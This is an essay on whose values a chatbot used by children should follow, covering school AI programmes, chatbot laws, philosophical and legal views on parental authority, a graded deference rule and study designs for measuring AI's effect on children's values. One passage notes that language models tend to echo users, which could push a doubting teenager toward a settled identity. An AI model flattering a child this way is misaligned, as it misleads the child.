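A government can influence a system's values by sponsoring its own model. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 and promoted it as reflecting Islamic culture. More often, governments choose a supplier. Estonia began its AI Leap programme in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades, working with companies that included OpenAI and Google. In December 2025, El Salvador announced that it would bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. A ministry can set the curriculum and bargain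 over safeguards, but unless it also gets a say in the model's principles, it adopts most of the supplier's default values. El Salvador's supplier is xAI, whose instructions to Grok had publicly gone wrong in July 2025. Researchers might later use such school programmes as natural experiments.

Since August 2023, China has required content from public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and forms emotional bonds with users. Under the draft, a provider would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians could also receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use and block particular characters. Chinese parents would get several of the controls that the American parents in Driscoll's study asked for, but the state would decide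 which values the characters may express.

American states have mostly not regulated which values chatbots teach. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of these laws had provisions for minors, according to Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). They typically require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, a procedure for users at risk of suicide, and limits on sexual content and manipulative design. A law dictating what chatbots teach about right and wrong would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which may protect both what chatbots say and users' right to hear it. JCOTS advises Virginia to regulate design rather than content.

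Its proposals would still affect how a child's values interact with an AI's. They include a default model with limited sycophancy and controls that let parents adjust features to a child's stage of development. By default, companies would not train on minors' conversations or retain their data between chats; OpenAI currently does both by default. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require online platforms to offer parental controls for minors' accounts, but it had not become law when JCOTS reported in August.

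These laws may also not cover the devices that young children use most. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which several other states have used as a model, exempts some smart speakers and video games. Far more young children use voice assistants than chatbots, according to parents surveyed by the Pew Research Center.

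## Whether a child's AI should defer to family or community values

A company could easily add a setting that lets parents tell a chatbot what their family believes about God, modesty or forgiveness. Whether the company should add one depends on who should be allowed to shape a child's values. Philosophers and judges have argued about that for decades, but they had parents, schools and governments in mind, so applying their arguments to AI is mostly inference.

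Deference means that a system follows a family's or community's values where they differ from its own defaults. It would affect children in very different situations. For example, a ten-year-old whose family is vegetarian for religious reasons might ask a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong. A thirteen-year-old might tell it that she has stopped believing in her family's God, and a nine-year-old might say that his father hits him.

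### Parents who want to pass on a way of life

William Galston, an American political theorist, defends parents' authority on the grounds of expressive liberty, the value of living by one's deepest convictions about what gives life meaning. For many people, raising children in their faith is a large part of living by it. Galston (2012), in *Parents, Government, and Children*, therefore wants society to give different ways of life as much room as it feasibly can. He accepts limits because each child is a separate person and society needs civil order, and he wouldn't let parents raise children to be servile. Galston (2004) adds that governments may prevent great evils but may not press everyone into one pattern of good life. An AI company isn't a government, but anyone who accepts this argument has reason to dislike a single set of default values for the whole world. A critic writing in The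 American Prospect (*Liberal Pluralism*) complains that Galston is often vague about what his principles require in practice.

In 1980, Ferdinand Schoeman defended parents' rights by appealing to intimacy. *Parents' Rights and Educational Provision* (2022) explains that he thought a close relationship needs privacy, so parents should have "a right against all the rest of society" to share their lives with their children. The state could use force only where a child faced a clear and present danger. Schoeman's right would also hold against AI companies, since they are outside the family.

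American courts have given parents some of this authority. In the best-known case, excerpted in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A court fined them $5 each, but the Supreme Court sided with them. It found that high school would expose the children to pressure to conform and take them away from their community just when they should be learning Amish work and preparing for baptism. It also found that one or two more years of school would achieve little by comparison.

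The Court limited this right to religion. If the Amish had rejected modern life on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did, they would have lost. On that reasoning, a Jain family could claim protection for its vegetarianism but a family of secular vegans could not. The European Convention on Human Rights is broader, requiring states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education (quoted in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Isherwood v Welsh Ministers*, 2022). Even so, the judge in that case found that parents in Wales had no fundamental right at common law to withdraw children from lessons.

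The latest American ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), concerns what younger children hear in class. In 2022 a Maryland school board added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to elementary reading lessons. It let parents withdraw their children at first, then stopped. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Court's majority ruled that they could opt their children out while the case continued. The majority asked whether the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the parents' religious beliefs. The answer depends on the child's age, on whether teachers present the material neutrally or with hostility to religion, and on whether pupils feel pressure to conform. The board had advised teachers to reply "That comment is hurtful" if a pupil said that a character "can't be a boy if he was born a girl".

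Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent that hearing an idea doesn't force anyone to give up a belief. She also argued that the constitutional right to practise a religion limits what a government may do to people but doesn't entitle them to its help in raising their children. In *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, Uddin (2025) reads the majority's ruling as a defence of pluralism, not as permission to remove gay and transgender people from schools.

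### The adult the child will become

Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Some of a child's rights, such as those to food and care, apply now, while adults hold other rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats Feinberg's example of an infant who can't yet walk. Someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk later. In the same way, parents who hide every way of life but their own from a child take choices away from the adult she will become.

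Galston doubts that children have such a right. Taken literally, the right is too demanding, because every upbringing closes some options. A child who spends hours practicing the violin has less time for football, and someone who grew up sampling ten religions can't later choose to have had an Amish childhood. A more modest version avoids this objection by requiring only that a child learn enough about other ways of life, and enough practical skills, to be able to leave.

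Matthew Clayton, a political philosopher at Warwick, asks more of parents than Feinberg did. Many liberals think a government shouldn't promote one religion, because people don't choose their government and it can force them to obey. Clayton points out in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013) that children don't choose their parents either, and that parents also force them to do things. A young child can't object to joining her parents' religion, but as an adult she may reject what they did. Parents can't predict what she will believe, and they can raise her well without enrolling her in any faith, so he thinks they should wait. The same applies to atheists who teach a young child to reject religion. In *Independence for Children* (2025), Clayton still wants parents to introduce children to competing views of the good life, but without steering them towards one.

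The weak point in Clayton's argument is the idea that parents should wait until a child can judge values for herself. Clayton compares parents who impose a religion to a surgeon who gives a comatose patient a nose job without asking. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, replies that children are unlike the patient because they ask questions, argue back and form values long before they are fully capable of judging them. Hohl would let parents try to persuade a child but not control what she ends up believing. On this view, parents must encourage questions, tell the truth, respect other views, and neither punish disagreement nor demand a show of loyalty.

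### What closeness allows

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift start from the premise that a child needs a loving relationship with adults who have authority over her. Parents can't give her that if they constantly hide what matters to them, so they must be free to share their values, and she will pick up some of them. But they must also help her learn to judge for herself. In *Family Values Reconsidered*, a reply to critics of their 2014 book, Brighouse and Swift admit that they hadn't been entirely clear about how far parents may go in shaping their children's values.

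Swift (2020) takes a stricter view in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*. A Christian father may take his daughter to church so that she knows him better, but not to make her a Christian, though he may hope that she will share his faith. A few visits would be enough to help her know him better, and years of compulsory attendance would go beyond that purpose.

Swift treats duties to other people differently, arguing that parents should deliberately teach honesty and respect for others as equals because how we treat people isn't just our own business. This distinction resembles the psychologists' distinction between moral and personal questions, but it doesn't settle the question about meat, because a vegetarian may see her diet as part of how she chooses to live or as a duty to animals that binds everyone.

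### Fellow citizens and minorities

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann argued that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over schooling. In her view, children will grow up to be citizens who have to settle disagreements with people unlike themselves, so they all need to learn mutual respect and how to weigh an argument, even if their parents object.

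Stephen Macedo defended this view in 1995 using a Tennessee case in which fundamentalist parents had objected to a series of school readers because the stories exposed their children to other faiths and ways of life. A federal appeals court ruled against the parents in 1987. Macedo agreed with the ruling, though he conceded that such lessons make some religions harder to pass on. He argued that a democracy can't survive unless its citizens hold certain beliefs, and that it is justified in teaching them. *Mahmoud* has since moved American law towards the parents, but it concerns what schools may require, while Gutmann and Macedo also asked what citizens owe one another.

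Minority communities have a different complaint, that the majority's values may absorb theirs. The United States and Canada once sent Indigenous children to boarding schools meant to make them give up their languages and religions, which officials described as education. In *Yoder*, the Court took seriously the danger that the Amish would have to assimilate or move away. Even without taking children from home, a chatbot could present the majority's customs as ordinary life and a small community's as exceptions that need explaining.

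Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, made the best-known liberal defence of this claim in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people need a culture of their own to make meaningful choices. Minorities may therefore ask for protection from the surrounding society's decisions, but may not use it to stop their own members from questioning or leaving. By this standard, a community could ask an AI company to describe its members' religion accurately and in their own language, but not to hide from the community's children that some people leave.

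The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) combines most of these claims. Article 5 protects the right of parents and, where local custom provides for it, the wider family or community to give guidance "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Article 14 gives the child freedom of thought, conscience and religion, again with parental guidance. Article 12 gives her a say in matters that affect her, and Article 17 gives her access to information from diverse sources. Article 29 requires education to develop respect for her parents' culture and for other cultures. Article 30 protects minority and Indigenous children's right to their culture, religion and language.

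The Convention doesn't rank these rights, so each side can cite it. A submission published by the UK Parliament takes it to mean that authorities should defer more to parents when a child is young. The Convention binds governments, not companies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that the United States hasn't ratified it. Still, most of the philosophers above could accept its idea that guidance should loosen as a child's abilities grow.

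### When the speaker is a company's product

Swift remarks that nobody thinks he may raise someone else's child in his religion. A company whose chatbot talks with children is also dealing with other people's children. It can't justify shaping their values by appealing to closeness, as Swift does for parents, because a chatbot has no life of its own to share with a child. An AI companion that imitates closeness would gain influence like a parent's without the relationship that justifies it.

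Hohl thinks parents should welcome the influence of teachers, aunts and neighbours on their children. To avoid dominating a child's values, parents should make sure she spends time with adults who don't share their opinions and whose views they don't control. If a chatbot could be such an influence at all, it would stop being one once it repeated whatever the parents had typed into its settings. But a popular model may talk to most of a school, far more children than an aunt influences. Hohl borrows from Anca Gheaus the idea that no one should have a monopoly of influence over a child, and a popular model's default values could create one.

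The right in *Mahmoud* also holds only against governments, so a family couldn't use it against the maker of an app that their daughter downloaded. They could use it against a public school that required her to work with an AI tutor, but the Court's remedy would be hard to apply because the school can't tell parents in advance what the tutor will say, as it can with a storybook.

A recent case from Northern Ireland suggests that opting out may not be enough. In 2022, a High Court judge ruled that a primary school's religious teaching wasn't "objective, critical, and pluralistic" (*In the matter of an application by JR87 and another*, National Archives). The parents could withdraw their daughter, but the judge found that doing so put an undue burden on them and risked stigmatising her. The European Convention's article on education also applies to Estonia's AI Leap school programme. The ministry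 there may need a tutor that handles religion fairly, rather than rely on opt-outs, because a pupil who skipped the AI lessons would also stand out.

A babysitter is perhaps the closest comparison. A decent babysitter would agree to serve no meat and say grace before dinner if the parents asked. She would refuse to tell the children that everyone who eats meat is wicked, and she would speak up about a bruise. But parents choose a babysitter and know she is there, whereas many don't know that their child uses an AI companion. The company that runs the AI also earns more if the child comes back, which gives it a reason to please the child as well as the parents.

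### Staying neutral, or saying "ask your parents"

A chatbot could try to avoid the dispute by refusing to answer and saying, "That's a question for your family." Answering this way respects the parents and acknowledges that a company has no special standing. Some parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of answer.

But children can also learn from what a chatbot won't discuss. If it says that hitting is wrong but declines to discuss meat, a child may conclude that meat isn't a moral question. If it will talk about anything except her doubts about God, she may conclude that doubting is shameful. No one seems to have tested this with chatbots, but young children do learn from what a teacher leaves out. In a 2011 study by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues, preschoolers whose teacher showed them one thing a toy could do explored it less than children who had seen the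 same thing happen by accident. They seem to have assumed that she would have shown them anything else worth finding. The finding may not apply to chatbots and moral questions, since those children were learning a fact from a person, and a ten-year-old may know that companies avoid controversy.

A child told to "ask your parents" may also be unable to do so. The thirteen-year-old may be typing her doubts to an AI because she is afraid to say them aloud, and the advice could be dangerous for the boy whose father hits him.

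Describing the disagreement is usually better than refusing to discuss it. The chatbot can say what different people believe and why, and leave the conclusion open. But if this neutrality covered everything people dispute, teachers in parts of the United States couldn't tell pupils that evolution happened, an objection Clayton takes seriously. A chatbot should therefore state facts plainly, including that animals can feel pain, and stay neutral only about the moral conclusions people draw from them.

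Religious critics object that treating their faith as one option among several already takes a side. ECLJ, a Christian campaign group, makes this complaint about the later ruling in the Northern Irish case in *UK Supreme Court Imposes Secularism in Christian Schools*. It thinks the judges should have asked only whether anyone forced children to believe. The objection has some force, because "Hindus believe that…" can sound to a Hindu child like a description of strangers. Wording that believers would recognise reduces the problem, but it won't satisfy parents who want the chatbot to affirm that their religion is true.

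### What each position would have the chatbot do

The table applies each position to the three children. Few of these writers discussed chatbots, so the entries are what their arguments seem to imply.

| Position | Is eating meat wrong? | Doubts about the family's faith | "My father hits me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental authority | Give the family's answer and its reasons | Encourage her to talk to her parents or clergy; don't argue for leaving | Help him get protection, since authority doesn't cover serious harm |
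| Open future | Explain several answers | Give her information and keep both believing and leaving possible | Protect him now and for later |
| Clayton | Explain competing views and endorse none | Steer her neither back to the faith nor away from it | Protect him, whatever the parents believe |
| Brighouse and Swift | Help her understand why it matters to her parents, and let her disagree | Help her stay close to them without pretending to believe | Protect him, because the relationship is failing him |
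| Civic education | Teach respect for people who eat differently | Tell her that believers and doubters are equal citizens | Tell him that the law protects every child |
| Minority communities | Present the family's practice as normal, not exotic | Mention doubters who stayed as well as people who left | Protect him, if possible with helpers who know his community |
| UN Convention | Give her information, with room for her parents' guidance | Respect her own freedom of religion and ask what she thinks | Protect him from violence, as Article 19 requires |

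Suppose a child's family avoids meat for religious reasons and her cousin's family eats it. A chatbot that deferred completely to parents would tell the child that eating meat is wrong and tell her cousin that it isn't. If the two compared answers, they would learn that the chatbot says whatever parents want. A better reply could give both children the same facts and arguments. It could tell the child that many people think killing animals for food is wrong because it hurts the animals, that her family's religion also teaches this, and that other people think eating meat is acceptable. It could then suggest that she ask her parents what the practice means to them. This would present her family's view without implying that everyone shares it.

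Children can live with this kind of disagreement. In 2010, Karen Hussar and Paul Harris reported on children aged six to ten, some of whom had become vegetarians although their families ate meat. Those children gave moral reasons, mostly the suffering of animals, but generally didn't condemn other people for eating meat. The study didn't involve AI, and these children were unusually independent.

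Under nearly every position, the thirteen-year-old is old enough for her view to count. In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the teenagers what they wanted. He thought a court should hear from a child mature enough to disagree with her parents before letting them decide. Swift worries about the emotional consequences of disagreeing, since a child who believes she would lose her parents' love by leaving the faith isn't really free to leave.

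A chatbot could make things worse by agreeing with her too quickly. She may have typed the message an hour after an argument with her father about clothes. Language models tend to support what users already say, so one might encourage her to treat a passing doubt as a settled identity, or encourage a newly devout teenager to adopt rules that her parents find extreme. A better response would be to ask what prompted the doubt and tell her that many believers have had doubts, and that some kept their faith and others left. The chatbot shouldn't tell her parents about the conversation. Keeping it private also protects her if her family might throw her out or hurt her.

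All the positions support protecting the boy. Even Schoeman, who gives parents wide privacy, lets the state step in when a child faces a clear danger. The chatbot should take what he says seriously, tell him that it isn't his fault and ask whether he is safe now. It should then help him reach emergency services, a children's helpline or an adult he trusts outside the home. It shouldn't promise that people who may have to act will keep what he says secret, or suggest that he sort it out with his father.

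### A graded rule

These cases suggest that the chatbot should defer to the family more on some questions than on others. It would follow the family on custom and religious practice, such as food, prayer or how to address an elder. Where people reasonably disagree about right and wrong, it would describe the disagreement fairly, including the family's view. No setting could switch off minimum standards, such as protection from abuse. As children grew older, they would get more privacy and more say over the settings.

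Each part of the rule has support from people who otherwise disagree. Galston could welcome the room for religious practice, and Feinberg and Clayton could welcome the fair description. Gutmann and Macedo would want the minimum standards to include treating other people as equals. The chatbot could also say whose view it was giving. It would be honest to say "In your family, people don't eat meat because…". Saying "Eating meat is wrong" because a parent had secretly instructed it to would fail Hohl's truthfulness condition. Clayton would still object to a chatbot that led a six-year-old in her family's prayers, and some parents would object to any mention of rival beliefs, so the rule is a compromise that neither has to accept as just.

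This rule also doesn't remove the company's values. Someone has to decide whether a question concerns custom or harm, and Haidt, Koller and Dias found that people in the same country can disagree about that. A family may regard a girl's modest dress as a moral duty while the company treats it as a custom. The company would at least have to publish its minimum standards and how it sorts questions, so that parents and communities could dispute them.

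Age is only a rough guide to maturity, and English law sometimes tests understanding instead. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough, whatever her parents say. A chatbot can't assess understanding as a doctor would, and it may not even know the child's age. A company would probably have to use age bands and let families move a child up early. Galston (2002) says that educators must recognise a child's growing capacity for independent judgement, so even a strong defender of parents could accept a schedule like this.

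Giving teenagers more privacy may not leave their parents less informed. Skyler Hawk and colleagues reported in 2013 that Dutch adolescents became more secretive when they felt their parents were invading their privacy, and that their parents later knew less about their lives. The study followed families over time but wasn't an experiment, and it predates chatbots. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that parents would learn more from full transcripts of a fifteen-year-old's chatbot conversations than from talking with her.

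### Where the rule gets difficult

Minimum standards work only if people roughly agree on what harm is. Hohl thinks arguments for hitting children fall outside reasonable disagreement, and that parents must shield a child from them. Sweden banned the practice in 1979, but every American state still lets parents use some physical punishment at home. Suppose a boy in Texas tells a chatbot that his mother smacked his hand. If the chatbot treated this as a crime, it would be wrong about the law, and if it called it normal, it might discourage him from mentioning worse treatment. Without judging whether smacking is acceptable, the chatbot could ask what happened and whether he was hurt or afraid, and tell him about help whatever he answers.

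Other disputes about harm are harder to handle this way. A ten-year-old who wants to fast for Ramadan is usually following a custom that her family manages sensibly, but the same fast could endanger a child with diabetes or hide an eating disorder. On gender, some parents think a chatbot harms a child by using the name she has chosen, and others think it harms her by refusing. The factors in *Mahmoud* offer some guidance. A chatbot can avoid scolding a child for repeating what her parents believe and still refuse to insult transgender people. But it can't stay neutral about a child's chosen name, because it has to call her something.

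Separated parents may want different settings for their child's AI. In a 2012 English case, *Re G*, a father wanted his children to attend strict Orthodox Jewish schools, while their mother preferred schools that offered more opportunities. The Court of Appeal upheld a decision in her favour. According to New Law Journal's *Family proceedings* (2012), the court asked what a reasonable parent would do in modern society and began its answer with equality of opportunity. That is close to Feinberg's open future. A father who sees a religious life as the best opportunity could fairly say that the court had taken a side.

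A chatbot has no authority to settle a dispute between parents over values. If it obeys whichever parent opened the account, it gives that parent an advantage that no court has granted. It could tell the child that the parents disagree, and it could follow any arrangement that both have accepted or a court has ordered. Companies should also consider that one parent might search a child's conversations for evidence against the other.

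Communities sometimes overrule families as well. Suppose a religious school gives pupils a tutor that tells girls not to plan on university, and one girl's mother, a member of the same religion, wants her daughter to be a doctor. Kymlicka's argument rules out this kind of pressure on a group's own members, even if the school says it is protecting a minority culture. The mother should be able to change what the tutor tells her daughter, and the girl should be able to learn about university even if her mother agrees with the school. The same reasoning applies when a government claims to speak for the whole community. Longbeard's Catholic system and China's draft rules both let an institution choose an AI's values, but a family can stop using a Catholic app far more easily than it can leave China.

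Telling a chatbot about abuse can put a child in danger even if the chatbot's reply is perfect. Many safety features warn a parent, who may be the one hurting him. A transcript that his father can read, or a saved memory that comes up when his sister borrows the tablet, could also expose him. A product that lets parents read conversations should tell the child so before he confides anything, and should never send a report of abuse to the person he has accused. Removing the conversation from the transcript may not be enough, because a suspicious parent could notice the gap.

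Automatic reports to the authorities would also cause problems. American states require teachers to report suspected abuse, but a teacher can usually look at the child and consult a colleague. "My dad hits me" may refer to a video game. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37% of American children, and 53% of Black children, are the subject of a child-protection investigation before they turn 18. Software that reported every ambiguous sentence would lead to more investigations, and minority families would have good reason to fear it. Trained people should therefore review serious disclosures before anyone contacts a family, and should act quickly when a child is in immediate danger. They would need to know which country the child is in, which adults live with him and whether he can safely answer a message.

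## How long-term influence could be measured

Nobody knows how much chatbots change what children value. If they hardly change it, the dispute over whose values a child's AI should follow would matter less. The experiments on moral persuasion followed adults for only about two weeks, and surveys of children's AI use don't measure values. A better study would have to follow children for years, and the researchers would first have to decide exactly what change to measure.

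### What to estimate

Suppose the girl who told her friend's secret keeps using the chatbot until she is thirteen. Its effect on her values is the difference between those she has then and those she would have had without it. Nobody can observe that difference, because she can't grow up both with and without the chatbot. Researchers can estimate the average effect across many children, but only if they find or create two groups that would have turned out alike without the chatbot.

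The measured effect also depends on what children would do instead. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot was worse than a stranger and no better than a journal, so its effect depends on which of these it replaces. A study of children's values would likewise have to specify the alternative, as well as the product, how much children use it and for what, and the ages at which they start and are tested.

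AI could change children's values in several ways. It could shift the average, for example by leading children to care more about keeping promises. It could make families more alike even if the average stayed the same. It could also make children resemble their parents less (a fall in parent–child value similarity) without changing the average or the overall spread.

### An illustration with one-tenth AI

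A simple model with invented numbers shows how these changes can come apart. Imagine that researchers score how strongly people feel bound by a promise, from 0 to 100, and that a child's score is

(1 − w) × the parent's score + w × the AI system's score + noise.

The noise term represents the effects of friends, temperament and luck. It averages zero and is independent of the parent's score. The weight w is the AI's share of the influence, so w = 0 means the AI has no influence.

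If the average parent scores 60 and the system scores 80, then with w = 0.1 the average child scores 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 62, a tenth of the way from the parents' average to the system's value. Before noise, a child whose parent scores 40 would score 44, and one whose parent scores 80 would score 80, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. Because variance depends on squared distances, the variance that children inherit from their parents falls to 0.9², or 81%, of what it was. If the system had scored 60 instead, the average wouldn't have moved, but the gap would have shrunk just as much.

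What happens to the correlation between parents and children depends on the noise.

| Variance of the noise | Correlation without AI | Correlation with w = 0.1 | Fall in total variance among children |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19% |
| Same as the parents' variance | 0.71 | 0.67 | 9.5% |
| Nine times the parents' variance | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.9% |

The AI lowers the correlation only when there is noise, because it shrinks the inherited variation but not the noise. Without noise, the correlation stays perfect because each parent's score still exactly determines the child's. The bottom row is probably closest to real families, and there the AI barely changes the correlation or the overall spread.

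Measurement error weakens the correlation further. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 for parents and 0.65 for children, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.65), or about 0.36. A less reliable questionnaire could therefore make it seem that a generation has grown less like its parents.

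Similarity between parents' and children's values may also start too low for a decline to be detectable. In *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents*, the few significant correlations between parents' and children's values ranged from −0.14 to 0.12, and none linked the same value in parent and child. Similarity also varies by value and by country. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* cites an East German study in which concern for others carried over between generations more strongly than ambition and power did. *Taking a Computational Cultural Neuroscience Approach to Study Parent-Child Similarities* cites research in which American mothers passed on their goals less than Chinese mothers did.

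Almost everyone ranks kindness above power, so even strangers look alike when researchers compare whole rankings of values. Researchers can account for this by matching children with random parents and checking whether the real pairs are more alike. *Intergenerational Transmission of Valence Bias Is Moderated by Attachment* used this check on a different trait, the tendency to read ambiguous signals as good or bad. Real parent-child pairs had a correlation of 0.26, and only 14 of 1,000 random shuffles produced one as strong.

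The model assumes that the system expresses the same view to everyone. A chatbot that echoed each family's or child's own opinions could instead preserve or widen the differences between them. Parents also use chatbots, so a mother and her daughter may both move towards the system's view and remain as similar as before.

### Measuring what a child values

Each method of measuring children's values suits certain ages and has its own errors. With some methods, a child can give an approved answer without holding the value it expresses.

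| Method | Usual ages | Main source of error | Could a child recite the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or animated surveys | From 5 or 6 to about 11 | Young children answer inconsistently | Yes |
| Written value questionnaires | Late childhood and adolescence | People use rating scales differently | Yes |
| Interviews about moral and conventional rules | From about 3 | Coders may interpret answers differently | The verdict easily, reasons about a new case less so |
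| Sharing and honesty tasks | From about 3 | One task predicts another poorly | Hardly, if being good costs something |
| Reports by parents and teachers | Any | They see only part of a child's life | No, but she can behave well in front of them |
| Reports by classmates | From about 8 | Popular children get better reports | No |
| Diaries and donated chat logs | From about 10 | Willing families are unusual | In a diary, yes |

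The most widely used picture survey has 20 drawings, two for each of ten values, such as helping others or being in charge. Children sort them as stickers from "very important" to "not at all important". Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues gave it to Swiss first-graders four times, with 1,342 children taking part (*Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, 2025). Because children must rank the pictures, they can't call everything very important. But this also means that one value can rise only if another falls, so the survey can't show whether a child has come to care more or less about all of them.

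Ranking also lowers Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how well answers to related questions agree. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues instead checked that compatible values lay close together in the children's answers and conflicting ones far apart. They also tried a digital version with 303 of the children and found it unsuitable at that age, which suggests that a large online study of six-year-olds could run into problems.

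Children can easily answer picture surveys with what adults want to hear. In *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, an experimenter asked 205 Israeli seven-year-olds, "How would you like to be in your future life." A child might well describe the person her teacher or chatbot says she should be.

*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 samples totaling 7,126 children and adolescents from six countries. Some of the younger children watched short animations in sets of five and chose the one most like them and the one least like them. Adolescents read descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them. A study that follows children from six to sixteen has to switch methods, so it should use both at one age to make the scores comparable.

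Children and adolescents in these samples whose values fitted together poorly, for instance because they ranked opposing values equally high, showed more change in their values afterwards. The average correlations between poor fit and later change ranged from 0.15 to 0.40. Daniel and colleagues see this as support for the theory that inner conflict drives change. Some of the correlation may be due to measurement error, since a child who sorts stickers carelessly will look both incoherent and changeable. Either way, children's values change a good deal without any chatbot, so a study of chatbots' influence needs a comparison group.

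Children's self-reports usually become more reliable with age. In *Measuring mental wellbeing in children aged 5 to 12 years*, a new wellbeing scale had an alpha of 0.66 among 43 children aged five to seven and 0.78 among 56 aged eight to twelve. Parents' reports had higher alphas, 0.82 and 0.86, but a parent can be consistently wrong. In the study by Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues, Swiss teachers' ratings had alphas of at least 0.80 for disciplined behaviour but only 0.63 to 0.71 for supportive behaviour, which is more relevant to a quarrel between friends.

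Behaviour is harder to fake, but a child's behaviour on one task only weakly predicts her behaviour on another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren tests in which they could cheat, lie or steal, and the correlation between one test and another averaged only about 0.2. Averaging several tasks gives a more reliable measure. If each pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.2, the average of eight has a reliability of (8 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 0.67. In one useful task, a child tosses a coin in private and wins a prize if she reports the right side. Nobody can tell whether a particular child lied, but if 80% of a group report winning, many of them lied.

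Researchers also need to know how much children use AI and what they discuss. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study by Anne Maheux's team at the University of North Carolina that collected usage data directly from young people's phones and tablets, so it didn't rely on them to remember their use accurately or report it honestly. But minutes of use don't show whether a child asked about fractions or a broken promise. Donated chat logs would, though children who have confided something shameful may be the least willing to donate theirs.

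### Why families who choose AI are different

The simplest study compares children who use chatbots a lot with children who don't. But parents who let a nine-year-old use one may be richer, busier or more trusting of technology than parents who forbid it, and may hold different values. Children also make their own choices about chatbots. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred an impersonal one. A child with worse family relationships might share her parents' values less even if she had never used a chatbot.

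Following people over time helps establish which change came first, but the answer can depend on the measure used. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single-question measure of loneliness, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. The choice of measure could easily affect findings about honesty too, since honesty is hard to measure.

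Other designs try to make the groups comparable.

| Design | What it compares | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Heavy and light users over time | Their families already differed |
| Random access or encouragement | Families who get an offer and families who don't | Many ignore the offer or use AI anyway |
| Random reply styles | Two versions of one chatbot | No group goes without AI, and children may abandon the version they like less |
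| Staggered school roll-out | Schools with an AI tutor and schools still waiting | Keen schools go first, unless a lottery sets the order |
| Age cut-off | Children just above and just below an age limit | Children lie about their age, and other things change at the same age |
| Product withdrawal | Users before and after they lose access | They switch products, and may keep the values they have formed |

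A large cohort gives a detailed picture of ordinary life. *Youth screen use in the ABCD® study* (2022) describes an American study that enrolled nearly 12,000 children aged nine and ten and collected repeated reports of their screen use. Most of those children are now adults, so studying AI in childhood would require a new cohort or an existing one with younger members.

Researchers can randomise more easily when they change an existing chatbot or offer a new one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion Replika or to do an unrelated activity. It notes that earlier trials of this kind lasted only three to five weeks. In a trial lasting several years, families without access would download another chatbot. Schools offer longer comparisons. In a national programme like Estonia's, researchers could compare the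 first year group to get AI with the one just too old for it, much as economists compared places with and without a television signal.

Age limits in commercial products are less useful. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that ChatGPT for Teens is only for under-18s, so researchers could compare users just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays. But this would compare restricted with unrestricted ChatGPT use, rather than use with non-use, and the two groups would have had nearly the same childhood. Many people also leave home or start work at about that age.

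Companies can withdraw AI chat from children without warning, so researchers who want to study the effects need to have measured the children's values beforehand. According to Axios' *AI companions*, Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s. A team that already had such measurements for its teenage users could have compared them with slightly older users who kept access.

### How many children a study needs

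An effect of d = 0.1 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is roughly half the effect of *Sesame Street* on social attitudes, but across millions of children it could still matter. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the study would detect it four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

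2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

children, or about 1,570 when d = 0.1. Halving the effect quadruples the number. Unreliable measures increase it too. With a reliability of 0.67, a true effect of 0.1 looks like 0.08, and each group needs about 2,350 children.

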